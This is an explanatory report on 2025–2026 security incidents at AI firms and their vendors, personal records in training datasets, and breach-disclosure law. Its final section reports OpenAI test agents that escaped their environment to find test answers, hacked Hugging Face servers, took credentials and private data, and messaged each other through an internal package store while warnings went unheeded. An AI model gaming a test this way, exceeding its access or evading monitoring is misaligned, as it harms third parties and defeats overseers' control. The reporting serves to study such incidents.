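According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group also knew how Anthropic named the web addresses of its other models, partly from data stolen from Mercor, and used this to guess the address of Mythos.

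The contractor's access evidently allowed more than it should have, so the group only had to find the address. Naming habits are not much of a secret, but an address is useless to someone without permission to open it. Anthropic would have been safer if the system had checked whether the particular person opening the address was allowed to use Mythos.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic did not name the vendor, and it may not have been Mercor.

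This statement is reassuring about Anthropic's other data and the model's weights, but less so about the use of Mythos itself. Anthropic had warned that the wrong people might use the model, and they could do that without leaving the vendor's environment. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that it had access. Its claims that it was only curious and had not used Mythos for attacks are harder to verify.

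David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence of this. He argued more persuasively that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, and that any of them could have been the source of a leak.

Bloomberg is the only source for the link to Mercor. If its report is right, the case shows how hard it is to estimate the harm from a breach when it happens. Someone reviewing the stolen files for Social Security numbers and grading guides could easily have ignored a few web addresses.

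### Why rival labs share the same vendors

Mercor's main competitors include Surge AI, Handshake AI and Scale AI. 茄子 calls Scale the leader in the field and lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its long-standing clients. In 2025 Scale left client documents publicly viewable. No intruder was involved, but Scale's clients, like Mercor's, had relied on another company to take precautions.

Labs share vendors mainly because experts are hard to find and a lab may need them only briefly. Recruiting 50 tax lawyers for a month would be slow and expensive for a lab. A vendor with several clients can offer the same lawyers steadier work and reuse its software for interviews, payments and grading. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in Mercor, told Riley that the company had built "something hard to replicate".

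About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop AI models, so a single intrusion could affect several direct competitors. Suppose four labs outsource equal amounts of work to four vendors, and thieves steal everything from one vendor. If each lab uses a different vendor, one lab loses all the work it outsourced, but if every lab divides its work equally among the four, each loses a quarter.

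Sharing vendors can make the theft worse even though the total amount of stolen work is the same. The thieves can compare four labs' methods, and a quarter of a lab's grading guides may be enough to work out the rest. But no lab loses everything at once, and each can move its work to the remaining vendors.

A vendor can reduce the damage from a breach by storing each client's files separately, with different passwords, and by deleting them when a project ends. Labs can demand this in their contracts and send only the instructions a task requires. They could also bring more of the work in-house, which 茄子 describes as a risk to Mercor's growth.

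Mercor benefits commercially from overlap between its clients' work. Foody wrote that labs and other businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and infrastructure, and that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". Mercor could do this without passing one client's secrets to another, but the overlap makes strict separation harder. Its range of clients may also widen. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking customers there, including Chinese AI developers.

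## Breaches that spread through connected services and shared software

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, a third-party software library. Several other breaches in 2025 and 2026 started outside the company that lost the data, either at a supplier or at the maker of a tool that one employee had tried. In the best-documented case, an intruder went from Context.ai, a small AI company, to the web-hosting company Vercel and then to Vercel's customers.

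### From a game cheat to Vercel's customers

Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other businesses, disclosed on 19 April 2026 that someone had broken into its internal systems. According to Vercel (2026), the intrusion began at Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee had used.

The breach at Context.ai probably started in February with malware on an employee's computer. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) identifies it as Lumma Stealer, which copies saved passwords and other login data. The employee had been downloading Roblox game cheats, which often contain such malware. The malware collected logins for the company's Google accounts, database and monitoring service. If this was a work computer, a rule allowing only approved software would have blocked the infection. Context.ai could also have made the stolen logins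 useless by cancelling them quickly, if it had known about the theft.

Hudson Rock calls this origin "highly probable". Its main evidence is that its collection of stolen data contains only one infected machine from Context.ai. Hudson Rock sells monitoring of such data, and it says it had the stolen logins for more than a month before Vercel's announcement. Context.ai's statement does not mention malware. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed, but the evidence comes from Hudson Rock.

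In March an intruder broke into Context.ai's Amazon cloud account. The company noticed, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one affected customer and shut the account down. It also retired the product that ran there, Context AI Office Suite, whose AI agents could act in a user's other apps. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the company learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the servers had not cancelled the tokens, because Google accepts a valid token wherever it comes from. Context.ai could have treated every token on those servers as stolen and cancelled them all in March, though the intruder may already have used some.

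One token belonged to the Vercel employee, who had signed up with a work Google account and clicked "Allow All". Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so it had no contract that might have prompted a security review. But its Google settings let employees grant outside apps very broad access. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* argues that blocking such grants by default would have prevented this one. That was probably the easiest point to stop the attack, because an administrator can require approval for all employees' apps at once.

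The intruder used the token to take over the employee's Google account, then got into their Vercel account and on to internal systems. Vercel has not explained exactly how. Trend Micro suggests a shared login, a password found in the employee's email or files, or another connected tool. Requiring a physical security key for internal systems would have made each of these routes harder, and giving the employee's account less access would have limited the damage.

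Finally, the intruder read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include database passwords and API keys. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive" so that no one could read it back later, but customers had to do this for each variable, and many people leave such options alone. Vercel found no evidence that the intruder had read any variables marked sensitive, so making that setting the default would have protected most of the keys.

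Vercel made it the default for new variables the day after its announcement, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026). Customers can still turn it off.

### What Vercel's customers lost

Vercel said the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers and later added a small number of accounts, but it gave no figures. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables, which can include keys, so a company with 50 projects could have as many as 1,500 variables. Customers had to replace each exposed key at the service that issued it, because deleting their Vercel account would not have disabled the keys.

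The worst outcome would have been an attack on Next.js, Vercel's widely used software for building websites. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check its published packages and found no tampering. It closed the incident on 16 October.

Someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, thought the seller was probably an impostor, and known members of the group denied involvement. The intruder moved so quickly and knew Vercel's systems so well that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, suspected AI had sped up the attack. An experienced attacker using ordinary scripts might have shown much the same speed and knowledge.

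One customer said OpenAI warned him on 10 April that an API key he had stored only at Vercel had leaked. Nobody has confirmed his account. If it is correct, the key had leaked at least nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, though Vercel may not have known at the time.

Trend Micro first wrote that the compromise began in June 2024 and lasted 22 months. On 21 April it corrected the start to February 2026 and the length to about two months, and withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed secrets across the whole platform. Some articles may still give the earlier timeline. Trend Micro also says in places that Vercel stored ordinary variables unencrypted. Vercel says it encrypted all variables, but its systems could decrypt those not marked sensitive, so encryption did little to protect them from an intruder already inside.

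CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* notes that Vercel and Context.ai each put some of the blame on the other. Both were partly right, since Context.ai lost the token and did not notice for weeks, and Vercel had let one employee's token give access to so much.

### Drift, Mixpanel and Fireworks

The harm an intruder can do after breaching a supplier depends on what the supplier holds. Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, held access tokens for its customers' other services. In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens and used them to open many companies' customer records. In SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026), Yagub Rahimov, who runs the security company Polygraf AI, said the attackers entered hundreds of customers' systems "without triggering a single login alert". An alert was unlikely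 because the chatbot was supposed to connect to those records.

The data stolen from OpenAI's analytics supplier Mixpanel in November 2025 included people's contact details but no keys. OpenAI's API customers therefore had to watch for convincing phishing emails. The Drift breach left customers to find out which data attackers had copied from their databases. OpenAI could have reduced the harm by sending Mixpanel less personal data, since an analytics company can count visits using random ID numbers instead of names.

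Fireworks held customers' keys as well as their data. Its October 2026 breaches led to a different kind of loss at each of three other companies.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder used Fireworks' credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Uber received a warning and cut the connection |
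| 24 October | An intruder reached Fireworks' research machines through a cloud provider |
| 29 October | Attackers put a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace |
| 2 November | Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to be test data |
| 3–4 November | Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data |
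| 8 November | Fireworks confirmed which Notion data was affected |
| 9 November | Notion notified affected customers, who made up fewer than 1% of workspaces |
| 10 November | Uber filed breach notices with US states |

In the first intrusion, the attacker used internal Fireworks credentials to read settings for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. As at Vercel, these settings contained keys that customers had stored. Fireworks has not explained how the attacker got the credentials. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

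Notion contacted customers a day after Fireworks confirmed the data. Fireworks was slower. It detected the second intrusion on 24 October, according to 杨, but did not contact Notion for another nine days. The delay was longer if the first intruder took the chats, but outsiders cannot tell which intruder did because Fireworks' November update does not mention Notion.

Notion deleted its data on 4 November, but this could not affect copies that thieves had already made. Notion then had to rely on Fireworks to learn what those copies contained. Cornelißen reports that the copies also included data some customers had volunteered for training experiments. Notion has switched off Insights, the feature that sent the chats to Fireworks, and plans to audit its most important suppliers.

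The storage key that Cursor had given Fireworks let its holder read files but not change them. Some of the coding-agent recordings it gave access to, mostly from 2025, contained credentials. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the attackers used these credentials to enter more of Cursor's systems. Fewer than 0.05% of users had recordings exposed.

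Attackers used a stolen credential to put fake copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplies Cursor's marketplace. The fakes were available for about 11 hours and tried to give the attackers lasting remote access to users' computers, according to Rojas (2026) in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. Cursor's *Security notice* puts the number of affected users at 5,000 or fewer.

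### Permissions that stay open

People grant these permissions in seconds and seldom review them. Someone who clicks "Allow All" to try an AI tool may use it for only an afternoon, but the tool keeps its access afterward. Its access token often still works after a password change, and the employer may not know the token exists.

A permission can outlast the product it was granted for. Context.ai retired its Office Suite in March, but in April it still had to warn users about tokens stolen from the product. Similarly, Cursor's old recordings contained credentials captured while an agent was working, probably months earlier, that still gave access to the company's systems in October 2026.

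None of the stolen tokens in these cases is known to have been years old. Context.ai launched the Office Suite in June 2025, so the Vercel employee's permission was less than a year old when the attacker used it. But such a permission can last indefinitely unless the service sets a time limit or someone cancels it. Even a time limit can fail if someone extends it by decades, as happened with Microsoft's public storage link.

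Misuse of old permissions is also hard to investigate. Trend Micro notes that many Google business plans keep only six months of records on how apps used their access. If a thief had been using a token for two years, the company might not be able to tell what the thief had read in the first 18 months.

The best remedy is for permissions to expire unless the employee renews them. People who receive too many renewal requests will approve them without reading, so a company could set short limits for apps that can read all of someone's email and files, and longer ones for tools that can read only a calendar. It should also cancel a supplier's tokens and keys when it stops using the supplier.

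### The Axios compromise and OpenAI's certificate

Attackers can also get into a company through code that its programmers install. On 31 March 2026, a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library, appeared online. The security company Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

OpenAI's automated process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version of Axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration. The process used a label that could point to different code over time instead of specifying an exact version. It also accepted new packages without waiting for others to find problems in them.

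This mattered because the process had access to OpenAI's code-signing certificate. Before releasing an app, OpenAI signs it with a secret key, and the certificate shows that the key belongs to OpenAI. The user's Mac checks the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the app since OpenAI signed it. But a thief with the key can sign a malicious program and make it look like ChatGPT.

Apple provides a second check called notarization. Developers send their apps to Apple, which scans them for malware. Macs block apps that Apple hasn't approved unless the user overrides the warning.

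OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, based on when the malware ran and when the process loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway. That was the right decision, because a stolen certificate could have made malware look genuine, and most users only had to install an update.

OpenAI delayed cancelling the old certificate because doing so would have made Macs refuse to install, or open for the first time, genuine apps signed with it. It arranged for Apple to stop notarizing new software signed with the certificate and gave users until 8 May to update. During those weeks, a fake app signed with the certificate would have had a valid signature but no notarization, so Macs would have blocked it by default. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificate.

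### TanStack and two laptops

On 11 May, three days after that deadline, TeamPCP, the group that had poisoned LiteLLM, released malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts that day's total at more than 170 packages across various projects.

The malware was a worm that spread itself by stealing credentials from programmers' computers and using them to publish infected versions of other packages those programmers maintained. The packages carried valid attestations, which are signed records of how and where software was built. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*, explains that the attackers had hijacked the projects' real release systems. The records could therefore be accurate even though the software was malicious.

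CyberInsider (2026) lists Mistral AI, the French model developer, among the projects whose packages the attackers compromised. It does not quote a statement from Mistral or describe any loss of the company's data. A compromised package endangers the developers who install it, but it is not evidence that anyone reached Mistral's models or research.

At OpenAI, the worm infected two employees' laptops and reached some of the internal code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers took a limited amount of credential material but no other information or code. The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac, Windows and Android apps, so OpenAI replaced them all. Mac users had to update again by 12 June because the certificate introduced in April was among those replaced.

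After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun phasing in a setting that makes computers refuse packages published too recently, along with software that checks where new packages come from. The rollout had not yet reached the two laptops. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download.

Companies normally introduce such a change gradually, since a bad setting could stop hundreds of programmers from working. But almost six weeks had passed since the Axios attack, and OpenAI could have started with the employees who had access to signing certificates. It could also have moved the certificates out of repositories that employees could open from ordinary laptops, since only the release process needs the key that signs the finished app.

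## Private records found in public training datasets

AI developers can also acquire private records without anyone breaking in, because they train models on public web pages copied in bulk. In 2025, researchers examined a small part of DataComp CommonPool, a free collection of captioned images for training AI models, and found passports, credit cards and the CVs of real people. All of it came from websites that required no password, but the people concerned had not always posted it themselves.

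### How a web-scale dataset is made

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, describe how CommonPool's curators, a group of researchers, built the dataset they released in April 2023:

1. **Crawl.** Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, runs software that visits web pages and saves copies. The curators used its copies from 2014 to 2022.
2. **List the links.** A program extracted the address of each image and its "alt text", a description that websites provide for people who cannot see the image.
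3. **Download.** The program fetched the images and got 16.8 billion.
4. **Filter.** Other programs discarded sexual or offensive material, marked faces and removed duplicates of images used to test models. That left 12.8 billion.
5. **Release.** The curators published a table of links and captions. Anyone who wants the images runs a script that downloads them from the original websites.

Datasets like CommonPool are too big for anyone to look through beforehand. Viewing every image in CommonPool at one per second, without breaks, would take about 400 years. Its curators warned that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. They intended it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. People have downloaded the DataComp collections 2.2 million times. Few companies disclose their training data, so it is unclear which commercial models were trained on CommonPool.

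A crawler cannot normally open pages that require a login, such as private social media profiles. But as Scientific American explains, it can copy blogs, personal websites and public LinkedIn profiles.

### The CommonPool audit

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded the links and captions of 12.8 million randomly chosen entries, 0.1% of the dataset, along with the images that were still available. They used one program to extract text from the images and another to flag names, identity numbers and similar details. They checked flagged images by hand because the software often flagged random digits as account or identity numbers.

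| Type of record | Entries searched | Confirmed by hand | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents and payment cards | 12.8 million | Several kinds, but no count | None |
| CVs and cover letters of people with an online presence | 12.8 million | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with human faces that the blurring tool missed | 100,000 | 854 | 100 million to 119 million |

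The identity documents included US driving licences, Social Security numbers and passports from several countries. Some images showed credit cards with the owner's name and security code. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and US states often make birth certificates public. MIT Technology Review's *AI training data set contains millions of personal records, researchers find* (2025) reports that the full dataset probably contains millions of images of passports, credit cards, birth certificates and other documents with personal information. The audit does not support that figure, since it gives no estimate for identity documents and its estimate for CVs is at most 200,000.

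A keyword search for CVs produced 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still had a working image. The researchers discarded images that were illegible, irrelevant or obviously fake, which left 805. They then looked for each person online, and accepted a match only if a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page shared at least three details with the CV, such as a job title, city and university. They confirmed 168 matches this way.

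Each CV in the sample represents about 1,000 in the full dataset, so the best single estimate from the 168 CVs is 168,000. The 95% confidence range in the table accounts for sampling variation, but not for CVs that the search missed, such as those in other languages, or for real people with no public profile. If all 805 were genuine, the total would be about 800,000. However, the estimate counts images rather than people, and 20 of the 168 CVs appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

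Most of the confirmed CVs gave contact details. Some also listed a disability, a passport number or the birth dates of the applicant's children, who had no say in sharing them.

### Faces the software missed

CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by using a detection program to mark faces so that the download script would blur them. Users can turn the blurring off, and the marks also make the faces easy to extract.

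To test the curators' program, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. Amazon's program found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' program had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or mistakes by Amazon's program.

The curators' program had found faces in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, so it probably missed 3 or 4% of the images with faces. At that rate, it leaves more than 100 million of the dataset's 12.8 billion images unprotected. The true number is probably higher, because Amazon's program also misses faces.

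Most of the missed faces were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, which makes them hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Blurring also does little to protect people named in the captions, and the curators had not removed those names.

Some photos also contained hidden data that cameras add automatically. In a sample of 5,000 images with location tags, 28.6% gave precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also included someone's full name.

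### Working keys in Common Crawl

Public web pages also contain passwords and API keys, usually because a programmer wrote them into the page's code. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan by Leon's employer, Truffle Security, of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which contained 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages.

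The scan found 11,908 live secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one in every thousand pages scanned. One key appeared 57,029 times. A secret counted as live if the service it belonged to accepted it when the company's software tried it. This is a stricter test than matching a CV to a LinkedIn profile, though it involves briefly using a stranger's credentials.

The article's title overstates the connection to DeepSeek. Truffle Security had no access to DeepSeek's training data, and DeepSeek released R1 the month after this crawl, so these pages probably came too late to be used to train the model. Leon's main concern was that models trained on such pages would learn to write keys into code. He did not blame Common Crawl, which had only copied what website owners published.

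A leaked key can be cancelled after it ends up in training data, unlike a home address or a photograph. Truffle Security could not realistically explain the problem to 12,000 website owners, so it contacted the services that had issued the most keys, and together they cancelled several thousand.

### Medical photographs in LAION-5B

The concern about photographs predates CommonPool. In September 2022 a Californian artist who uses the name Lapine searched for her face on Have I Been Trained, a website that lets artists check whether a training dataset includes their work. According to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022), she found medical photographs of herself and said she had refused permission to share them. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) reports that her doctor had taken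 them in 2013.

The photographs were in LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion image links compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Lapine's doctor died in 2018, and she assumed that someone had stolen the pictures afterwards and put them online, though nobody has confirmed this.

One of LAION-5B's creators replied that the website showing the pictures was responsible, because LAION hosted no images. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* adds that LAION considered removal requests only when the dataset linked an image to details such as a name, phone number or address. Lapine's face alone would probably not have been enough for LAION to consider a request, although EU law treats a recognisable face as personal data.

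LAION did not withdraw the dataset until December 2023, after *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the report from a journalist one day before publication and had no time to act first.

In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. It had compared its links with lists from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 matches, many of which were probably already dead. It also removed links to photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported. The Human Rights Watch list had 399 links, and LAION said only some of them led to private information. People who want the new version must now give their affiliation and agree to conditions.

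These changes would not have helped Lapine much, since neither kind of list would normally include an adult's medical photographs. Human Rights Watch (2024) had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 6,000 entries, and expected that many more identifiable children remained in it.

### What removal can achieve

Removing a link from a dataset keeps the image out of later downloads, but the image stays on the original website, and the dataset may still link to copies elsewhere. Hong and colleagues traced one Social Security number to a document that the number's owner had apparently posted on social media. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

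If a website deletes an image, every link to that copy stops working. All of CommonPool's images were available when its curators built the dataset in 2023, but two years later 21.4% failed to download. Some had disappeared and others were on websites that blocked the download script, but their captions remained in the dataset's table.

Neither kind of removal affects copies that people have already downloaded. LAION asked everyone with the old dataset to delete it or remove the entries that are missing from the new one. It has no way to check whether they did, and CommonPool's many downloaders would be no easier to track.

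Models are even harder to correct than datasets. A model does not store its training images as files, so there is no image file to delete, but researchers have made image generators reproduce some training images almost exactly. This does not mean that every photograph in a dataset can be recovered. A developer can retrain the model without the image, which is expensive, or try "unlearning" methods that adjust the finished model. These methods can make the problem worse, because further training sometimes makes a model more likely to reproduce what it has memorised.

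A developer can also stop distributing the model. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. Runway then removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, but people who already had a copy could keep using it.

### Was the material already public?

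Curators argue that they only list what is already on the web. LAION also makes the strong point that open datasets let outsiders find mistakes. Hong and colleagues, Thiel, and Human Rights Watch could do their work only because the datasets were open. AI companies' private collections may contain the same records, but outsiders cannot check them.

The argument about links is weaker because the curators also distribute captions, which can contain names and medical conditions, and CommonPool comes with a script for downloading the images. The original website still has the most power to remove an image.

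Critics say collecting scattered records makes them easier to find. A CV on an old website is public, but few people will come across it. Once it is in a searchable dataset, a stranger can look for thousands like it at once. Someone else could have found Lapine's photographs with the same search tool she used. Critics also say people never agreed to this use, and many of the images went online before image generators were widely known.

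How convincing this argument is depends on the record. Someone who posts a CV for any employer to read loses little privacy when a dataset links to it, unless it contains a home address or a child's birth date. Lapine had agreed only to let her doctor keep the photographs, so their presence online is not evidence that she wanted them there.

### What data-protection law says

The GDPR has no general exemption for public data. A company that copies a person's photograph from a website needs a legal basis, and AI developers usually claim a "legitimate interest". They must show that the interest is lawful, that they need the data for it, and that the person's rights do not outweigh it.

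California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information. For information that people post themselves, a business must have reasonable grounds to believe that they lawfully made it public. Hong and colleagues argue that a business using a crawler can never have such grounds, because the crawler cannot distinguish a deliberate post from a leaked file. Their argument is persuasive for medical photographs but less so for news articles, which both states' laws treat as public. California's law applies only to businesses, so it probably covers companies that train on CommonPool but not the academics who made it.

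In Germany, a consumer organisation tried to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The Cologne Higher Regional Court rejected its application on 23 May 2025, accepting Meta's legitimate interest (Taylor Wessing, 2025). heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the decision also covers sensitive data such as health information, and that Germany's federal data protection commissioner called it "unbelievable".

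Mondaq points out that the ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. It also gives limited support to people who build datasets from the whole web, because Meta had told its users about the training and let them object, whereas LAION had no relationship with Lapine and no obvious way to warn her.

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft confirms that the GDPR applies to personal data copied from public websites. Developers might not have to notify each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but they should filter out unnecessary personal data and avoid websites that clearly object to copying. Sensitive data remains forbidden in principle, though the board may tolerate small amounts collected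 by accident if the developer has taken steps to prevent it.

CommonPool's download script would fall short of this advice because it ignores websites' robots.txt files. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, objects in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* to giving such an old and basic file legal force. The guidance does not cover organisations that only collect data for others to use, so it may not apply to Common Crawl.

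EU governments want to make the legal basis more certain, and on 21 October 2026 they agreed on a proposed Article 88bis of the GDPR, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would almost always prevail. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes it more mildly, as writing into law a basis that many developers already use. The text is only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament will probably not adopt its own position until February 2027.

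## What companies must disclose about breaches and what they have disclosed

The GDPR also sets out what a company must do after a personal data breach, and several newer laws address serious incidents at AI companies. Because each law covers only certain kinds of harm, a company can lose valuable research, or have its own software break into someone else's systems, without having to tell the public.

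### The main duties

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after learning of it, where feasible | The data protection authority, and the people concerned if the risk to them is high | Code, research and model weights that contain no personal data |
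| US state breach laws | Outsiders get listed details, such as a name with a Social Security number | Varies; 30 days in California and New York | The people concerned, and often the state attorney general | Most chat text |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges important to investors | Four business days after that judgement | Investors, through a public filing | Companies that are not listed |
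| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Thefts that injure nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not yet in force |
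| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | Near misses and, arguably, models that were never on sale |

Under privacy and breach laws, whether a company must disclose a breach depends on what data the intruder obtained. Uber filed notices with US states in November 2026 because an intruder had read driver's licence data. Most state laws require notice of a stolen chat only if it contains a type of personal data listed in the law.

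Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay. The company then normally has 72 hours to report the breach to its regulator. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this limit to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only when the risk to people is high. The proposal, part of the same package as Article 88bis, is not yet law.

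The AI Act itself sets no reporting deadline in days. The deadlines come from the code of practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI signed in 2025, although *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) attributes two of them, 15 days and two days, to the Act. The code allows two days for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover.

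California exempts reports under SB 53 from public records requests, so outsiders may learn nothing about an incident even when a company has to report it.

Suppose a thief copies two years of research notes from an AI lab, including a list of training methods that failed. The researchers' names are personal data, but exposing them is unlikely to put anyone at much risk, so the GDPR probably requires no report. The notes contain no Social Security numbers or model weights, and the theft caused no deaths. A publicly traded lab would have to decide whether the theft matters to investors. For a private lab, the closest fit is the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but the lab could argue that notes are not a model. OpenAI's silence about the 2023 theft from its employee forum would probably still be lawful.

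### Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's discovery

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents, which are AI models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

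OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents exchanging messages through an internal store of software packages. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

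OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or realise what the agents' communication meant. No rule in the table clearly required OpenAI to report any of this. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that under the EU code, companies must consider near misses in their own risk assessments but have to report only serious incidents.

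Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intruder's last action that it later traced. The notice identified the cause as a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the site's processing software, and said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. It advised users to replace their access tokens, gave an address for questions and said the company had told law enforcement. It also said that Hugging Face did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data or whose model was responsible. It did not say how many people were affected.

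On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.) On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, and the companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

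OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. OpenAI (2026) named one of the models, described the type of test and acknowledged reducing the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI did not mention the warnings of May and June in this statement. But in a later post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had written elsewhere about early signs of such behaviour. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The full report followed on 26 August and included the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents had read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

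Once OpenAI knew that the intruder was its own, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, and the August report is unusually detailed. But the case exposes a weakness in deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of a problem. If junior staff see a warning and don't pass it on, the company may be able to argue that it was not yet aware.

OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour, but it set the terms of the review. According to Nolan, the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI gave the investigators only a few days at its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish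 records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did.

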